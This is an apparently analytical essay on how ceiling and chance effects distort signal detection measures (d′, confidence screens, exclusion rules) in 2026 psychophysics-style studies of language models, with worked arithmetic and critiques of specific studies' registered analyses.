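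The only information about the observer in the middle column is the absence of errors. An observer with a true d′ of 6 and a neutral criterion makes about one mistake in 740 trials, so 87% of experiments with 50 trials of each kind would contain none. In those experiments, the corrected d′ would be 4.67, the same as for an observer with a true d′ of 8. The correction has little effect on moderate rates, but when two conditions are both free of errors, any difference in their corrected d′ comes only from their trial counts.

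### Close to the ceiling

Estimates of d′ become less precise well before accuracy reaches 100%. In a forced choice between two options, a rise in accuracy from 75% to 76% adds 0.04 to d′, while a rise from 97.5% to 98.5% adds 0.30, so the same error in measured accuracy causes a larger error in d′ near the ceiling. Measured accuracy varies less by chance there, but not by enough to compensate. Estimating d′ as precisely at 97.5% as at 75% takes about four times as many trials, and at 99.9% almost fifty times as many.

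In his March 2026 study of confidence, Cacioli checked whether sensitivity estimated from log-probabilities agrees with sensitivity estimated from forced choices. He gave three models 2,000 trivia questions with four options each, and chose wrong options that resembled the right one in topic, length and meaning. The questions were still too easy. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B got 97.5% right (a d′ of 3.31), Mistral 94.5% (2.85) and the base version of Llama 80.4% (1.91). Across five subject areas, the two measures correlated at 0.84, 0.82 and 0.46, but none of these was significant.

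Cacioli blames low statistical power as well as the ceiling, and recommends making the wrong options hard enough to lower accuracy to between 70% and 85%. But the base model was already in that range and had the weakest correlation. With only five subject areas, a correlation must reach 0.88 to be significant, so harder options alone would not have fixed the comparison. The two measures also concern different abilities, since one reflects how well the model picks the answer and the other how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

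It takes only one perfect rate to distort d′. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether six models can tell words they have produced from words the user supplied. In the first experiment of this July 2026 study, the model copied or completed a word pair and then said where the second word came from. If the model's own words are the signal, every model had a hit rate of 100%, because the word it had just written was still in the conversation. With 144 such trials per condition, the correction gives 144.5/145 = 0.997, and therefore

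d′ = 2.70 − z(F)

c = −½ [2.70 + z(F)]

Combining the two gives d′ = 5.40 + 2c, so sensitivity and bias are the same number on different scales, and both depend only on the false-alarm rate. In one condition, Gemma 3 12B claimed 52% of the user's words as its own. It did no better than chance on the user's words, yet the formula gives a d′ of 2.65. The same percentages would have given about 1.9 with 20 trials of each kind and 3.2 with 1,000. Ranjan and colleagues warn in their supplement that d′ in this experiment does not measure discrimination.

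Their second experiment put a delay between the word pairs and the questions about them, which brought every model's average below the ceiling. But each run had only five or ten test words from each source. If they used the same correction, a flawless run would score 2.77 with five words and 3.38 with ten, so comparing short and long runs confounds memory load with the number of trials. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.28 in short runs with feedback, which is not far from the maximum.

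Ranjan and colleagues also tested whether confidence tracked accuracy within each run. They couldn't calculate this for about 5,190 of 9,600 runs, because the answers were all right or all wrong, or the confidence never changed. A model that is right 90% of the time will get all five answers right in 59% of runs, so these exclusions remove good performance as well as very bad performance. The remaining runs overrepresent models and conditions with middling accuracy. The researchers report where the exclusions fell. For one version of Gemma 3 27B, they excluded all 400 runs in the condition with its own words and no feedback, and the model had been wrong every time in 376 of them.

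### A steering test with no room to move

A ceiling can also hide the effect of an intervention. The registered steering test in Cacioli's study of Weber's law measured changes in the probability of the answer on digit comparisons that both models already got right at least 97.6% of the time. Llama's average logit difference on such comparisons is about 8. Reducing a logit difference of 8 by 1 lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.9991. On a hard comparison with a logit difference of 0.5, the same reduction lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.38.

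The pass mark was 75%, and the models reached 51.5% and 43.0%, so Cacioli recorded the hypothesis as failed. He could have kept the digits and measured the change in logits, as he did in the study of categorical perception, instead of switching to the harder comparisons described in the previous section. A logit difference can still grow or shrink when the probability is practically 1.

### What the rule in the categorical-perception study removed

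For that study, Cacioli registered an exclusion rule before collecting data. If accuracy on the comparison task was at least 99% or at most 51%, d′ would count as uninformative, and he would declare the hypotheses that depended on it "not evaluable". The rule caught all six models. Four were right at least 99.9% of the time, which allows about one error in 900 trials, and Phi-3.5-mini and the base version of Llama-3-8B were at chance. Four hypotheses went untested:

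| Hypothesis | Prediction | What the test lacked |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | d′ is higher for pairs that cross the boundary | errors |
| H2b | discrimination is better than the labels predict | errors and, in most models, a clear boundary in the labels |
| H3 | meta-d′ exceeds d′ at the boundary | wrong answers with confidence to compare |
| H5 | the M-ratio is higher across the boundary | wrong answers with confidence to compare |

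The preprint's summary gives only the missing boundary as the reason for H2b. But Gemma and Qwen did have a boundary in their labels, so the obstacle for those two models was the ceiling.

The rule kept Cacioli from mistaking a difference in trial counts for a difference in sensitivity. If 600 of the 900 trials crossed the boundary and a model answered all 900 correctly, the correction and the forced-choice formula would give a d′ of 4.15 across the boundary and 3.84 within the categories. H2 would appear to hold only because more trials crossed the boundary. With the trial counts reversed, it would appear to fail. The rule also kept Cacioli from taking two perfect scores as evidence that the boundary makes no difference.

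Its thresholds are cruder than necessary because they don't depend on the number of trials. An accuracy of 99% on 900 trials means nine errors, which is enough to estimate a rough overall d′ but averages less than one error per combination of distance and pair type. A model that guesses on all 900 trials will score above 51% about a quarter of the time and be counted as informative. Requiring a minimum number of errors per condition and a confidence interval that excludes chance would work better.

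The rule also skews the overall results, although Cacioli applied it honestly. Hidden-state distances vary whether or not the model's answers do, so a ceiling on accuracy could not exclude the geometric hypotheses from testing. Of the ten entries in the preprint's summary, four are supported, one is a control that came out as hoped, one is not supported and four are not evaluable. Those last four are the tests that could have shown that the boundary does not affect how well a model tells numbers apart.

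The remaining tests were less able to count against the theory. H8 predicted that some models would show the boundary in their hidden states without being able to report it, so failures on the identification task counted in its favour. H6, the one unsupported hypothesis, predicted that temperatures would show a similar boundary, and Cacioli reads its failure as evidence for his structural account. Every result that could be evaluated was therefore taken to support the theory. The discussion lists signal detection theory among the methods the study applied, although the study could not evaluate any hypothesis about d′.

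The ceiling was foreseeable from the Weber study, which had used digit comparisons as a control and registered a prediction that models would be at the ceiling. Llama and Qwen both scored 99.9% on those comparisons.

### Reading the confidence that was left

Without d′, the size of the logit difference was the only remaining measure of discrimination. It was significantly larger for pairs across the boundary than for pairs within a category in five of the six models. The standardised effects and d′ both divide a difference between two means by a spread, but they compare different means. The instruction-tuned Llama's effect of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen pair from across the boundary has a larger logit difference than a randomly chosen pair from within a category about 62% of the time, if both distributions are roughly normal. For Qwen, with an effect of 0.23, this happens about 56%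 of the time.

A model can become more confident without discriminating noticeably better. Llama's average logit differences of 8.39 and 7.77 correspond to wrong-answer probabilities of about 0.0002 and 0.0004 at a temperature of 1, a difference of about two errors in 10,000 trials. The result is evidence that something about the boundary affects the model's output, but H2's prediction of better discrimination is still untested.

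The effect was also inconsistent across distances. Cacioli divided the pairs into six groups by logarithmic distance, and the difference was significant in four groups for Llama and Gemma, three for Mistral and two for Qwen. He applied the exclusion rule to d′ but not to confidence, so the five successes include the base version of Llama, whose choices depend only on position. It would be fairer to exclude that model and count four successes out of four capable models.

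### Durations, distances and a fallback that Cacioli did not run

Chance performance is easier to handle arithmetically than ceiling performance. With 900 forced choices, an accuracy of 50% gives a precise d′ estimate of 0, with a standard error of about 0.06. But the result is hard to interpret, because a model may score 50% when it lacks the ability, misunderstands the question, or has a position bias that outweighs its evidence. If nearly every answer is a guess, researchers also can't tell which comparisons are harder.

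In the Weber study, both models were at chance when they compared durations or physical distances:

| | Durations | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.1% | 50.0% |

Their hidden states still fitted a logarithmic scale for both. In the abstract, Cacioli describes this as geometry without the corresponding ability and calls it the study's most informative dissociation.

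However, the questions mixed units, as in "1 year" against "200 days", so a model could fail because it converts units badly. Cacioli had anticipated this in his registered plan, which included a check of whether equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, have similar hidden states. If their cosine similarity was below 0.70, he would switch the analyses of duration and distance to a single unit. The similarity was below 0.70, but he did not run the single-unit analyses.

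An appendix to the preprint gives two reasons for not using the fallback. The first is that both models were at chance, so Cacioli considered the two domains compromised "regardless of format". The second is that the fallback could not have changed the study's overall verdict on Weber's law, which is correct because Mistral had already failed the test with plain numbers. But the first reason assumes what the fallback was meant to test. If the models had compared 120 seconds with 300 seconds correctly, the supposed gap between geometry and ability would have been a problem with unit conversion.

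Cacioli also says that the missing run does not affect the geometric results. But he measured those with mixed units too, so they have the problem with unit words described earlier. Computing time was hardly an obstacle, since he reports that the whole experiment takes less than 30 minutes per model on one graphics card. He concedes in the discussion that the omission weakens the claim.

Both studies tested Cacioli's claims less fully than they could have. In one, he followed a registered rule that removed tests his account might have failed, and in the other he skipped a registered step that might have removed one of his main findings.

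### Screens for confidence ratings

Stated confidence can get stuck at the top of its scale, as accuracy can. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the answers received a rating of 95 or more, and two models never gave a rating below 50. Cacioli argues that researchers should reject such ratings before computing calibration error or ROC area, and used a screen modelled on personality questionnaires, which contain scales to catch people who answer "true" to everything.

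Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, sets out the screen in a corrected second version. It divides the answers into right and wrong, and the confidence into high and low. In the notation used earlier for confidence, H₂ is the share of right answers with high confidence and F₂ the share of wrong answers with high confidence. The screen looks for three patterns:

| Pattern | Threshold | "Invalid" only if the 95% interval |
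|---|---|---|
| Confident about nearly all errors | F₂ of 95% or more | lies above 90% |
| Doubtful about most right answers | 1 − H₂ of 50% or more | lies above 40% |
| Confidence points the wrong way | F₂ − H₂ above 0 | excludes 0 |

If a result passes a threshold without meeting the condition in the last column, the verdict is "Indeterminate". A "Valid" verdict requires H₂ to be clearly higher than F₂. Cacioli added this requirement after simulations in which a model that kept 80% of its answers at random passed the earlier version about half the time.

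He applied the screen to the keep-or-withdraw test mentioned earlier, using twenty models and 452 two-choice questions. Fifteen models were Valid and four were Indeterminate. DeepSeek-R1 was Invalid because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers.

Accurate models are hard to classify because they make so few errors. If a model is confident about all of its n errors, the lower end of the interval for F₂ is

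n / (n + 3.84)

which first exceeds 0.90 at n = 35. If it is confident about 95% of its errors, the screen needs 139 of them. A model that gets 95% of questions right has to answer 700 to produce 35 errors, and one that gets 99% right has to answer 3,500. Ten of the twenty models made fewer than 35 errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, which looks like blanket confidence, and the verdict was still Indeterminate.

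Each verdict applies to one way of asking for confidence and reveals little about the model in general, so it is a poor basis for dropping a model entirely. Three of the five models that did not pass the screen (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking) had ROC areas of 0.745 to 0.769 in the earlier comparison of 33 models by stated confidence, above its average of 0.697. The 1-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 passed, but their areas in that comparison were only 0.498 to 0.566.

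For ratings from 0 to 100, the verdict also depends on the cutoff between high and low. With a cutoff of 50, Cacioli found 24 of the 33 models Invalid. With a cutoff between 90 and 95, which split the models' ratings more evenly, 28 or 29 were Valid. But passing at these cutoffs can mean very little, since Gemma 3 12B passed at 95 with an area of 0.505, close to chance.

All seven small models in the saturation study were Invalid, but that study split the ratings at 50 and used the older screen. Their ROC areas ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so the ratings ranked the answers a little better than chance. Cacioli rejected five of the seven because more than 95% of their ratings fell on one side of 50. The corrected screen treats this only as a warning, because a model can keep nearly all its answers and still have very useful confidence. For example, if a model gives 980 right answers and 20 wrong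 ones, then withdraws only half of the wrong ones, it keeps 99% of its answers. At least one of the seven verdicts would probably change, because the lowest F₂ among those five models was 94.9%, just under the threshold.

The first version of the screen reported that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was inverted, meaning that it was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. But in one part of the test, R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 questions, and the software had recorded these refusals as confident errors. Cacioli now removes unanswered questions before computing anything. He made this and other changes after seeing the data, so he calls the current verdicts descriptive. They are also unstable. When he screened random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

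### Remedies and what they cost

A pilot test is the easiest protection against ceiling effects. Fifty comparisons take seconds to run and are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 80% from one of 99.9%. The main experiment needs new items, because the model would repeat its pilot answers, and an experimenter who kept the items it got wrong would be setting its score in advance. The pilot should come before registration, which is supposed to fix choices such as the difficulty.

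Harder items can bring accuracy into a useful range. Comparisons such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight" gave scores of 75% to 84%, or a d′ of roughly 0.9 to 1.4. But harder items may test something else. The Weber study also had the models compare expressions such as "47% of 89" and "38% of 112" without calculating exactly. Llama got 57.9% right and Mistral 69.0%, and neither did meaningfully better when the ratio was larger. Cacioli suspects that Mistral scored higher because it tends towards exact calculation. Mixed notation could also remove the step from one digit to two that an experiment on the boundary at 10 is meant to test. In "nine or 12", for example, the smaller number has no digits.

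A new response format can fail too. In the saturation study, Cacioli replaced the 0–100 scale with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. The instruction he quotes asks only for a confidence class, so the models may have left out the answer.

Psychophysicists often let the difficulty adapt to the observer. In a common staircase procedure, the comparison gets harder after two right answers in a row and easier after every wrong one. The procedure settles where both moves are equally likely. If p is the chance of a right answer, that is where

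p² = ½, so p = 0.71

Requiring three correct answers in a row moves the target accuracy to 0.79. With a language model, every step needs a new item of the chosen difficulty. Each model therefore ends up with different items, so researchers compare thresholds instead of scores. Most trials also fall near a single difficulty, so the rest of the psychometric function is poorly measured.

A staircase works only if the experimenter can make the task hard enough. Llama was right on 75% of the mixed-expression comparisons even at the smallest ratio, 1.05, so a staircase with a target of 71% would have reached that ratio and stayed there. With plain digits, the hardest comparison of whole numbers is between neighbours such as 8 and 9, so a staircase can't find a threshold for a model that gets those right.

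Graded measures such as the logit difference avoid the ceiling with no extra work if the logits are available. The experimenter should register a separate prediction for the graded measure in advance, because someone who turns to graded measures only after d′ has failed can choose among several. The experimenter should also check, on items hard enough to produce errors, that larger logit differences go with fewer mistakes.

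Exclusion rules are still necessary. A useful rule sets a minimum number of errors, applies to every measure that depends on the same answers, and is reported with the number of cases it removed from each model and condition. If the excluded cases have usable values, the experimenter can report the result with and without them. If not, as with the 5,190 cases in the source-memory study, the experimenter can pool trials from many runs. Ranjan and colleagues partly did this by comparing average confidence on right and wrong answers in the 4,519 of 4,800 runs that had both. They found no overall difference. Without feedback, confidence was 0.06 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, on a six-point scale, and with feedback it was 0.06 points lower.
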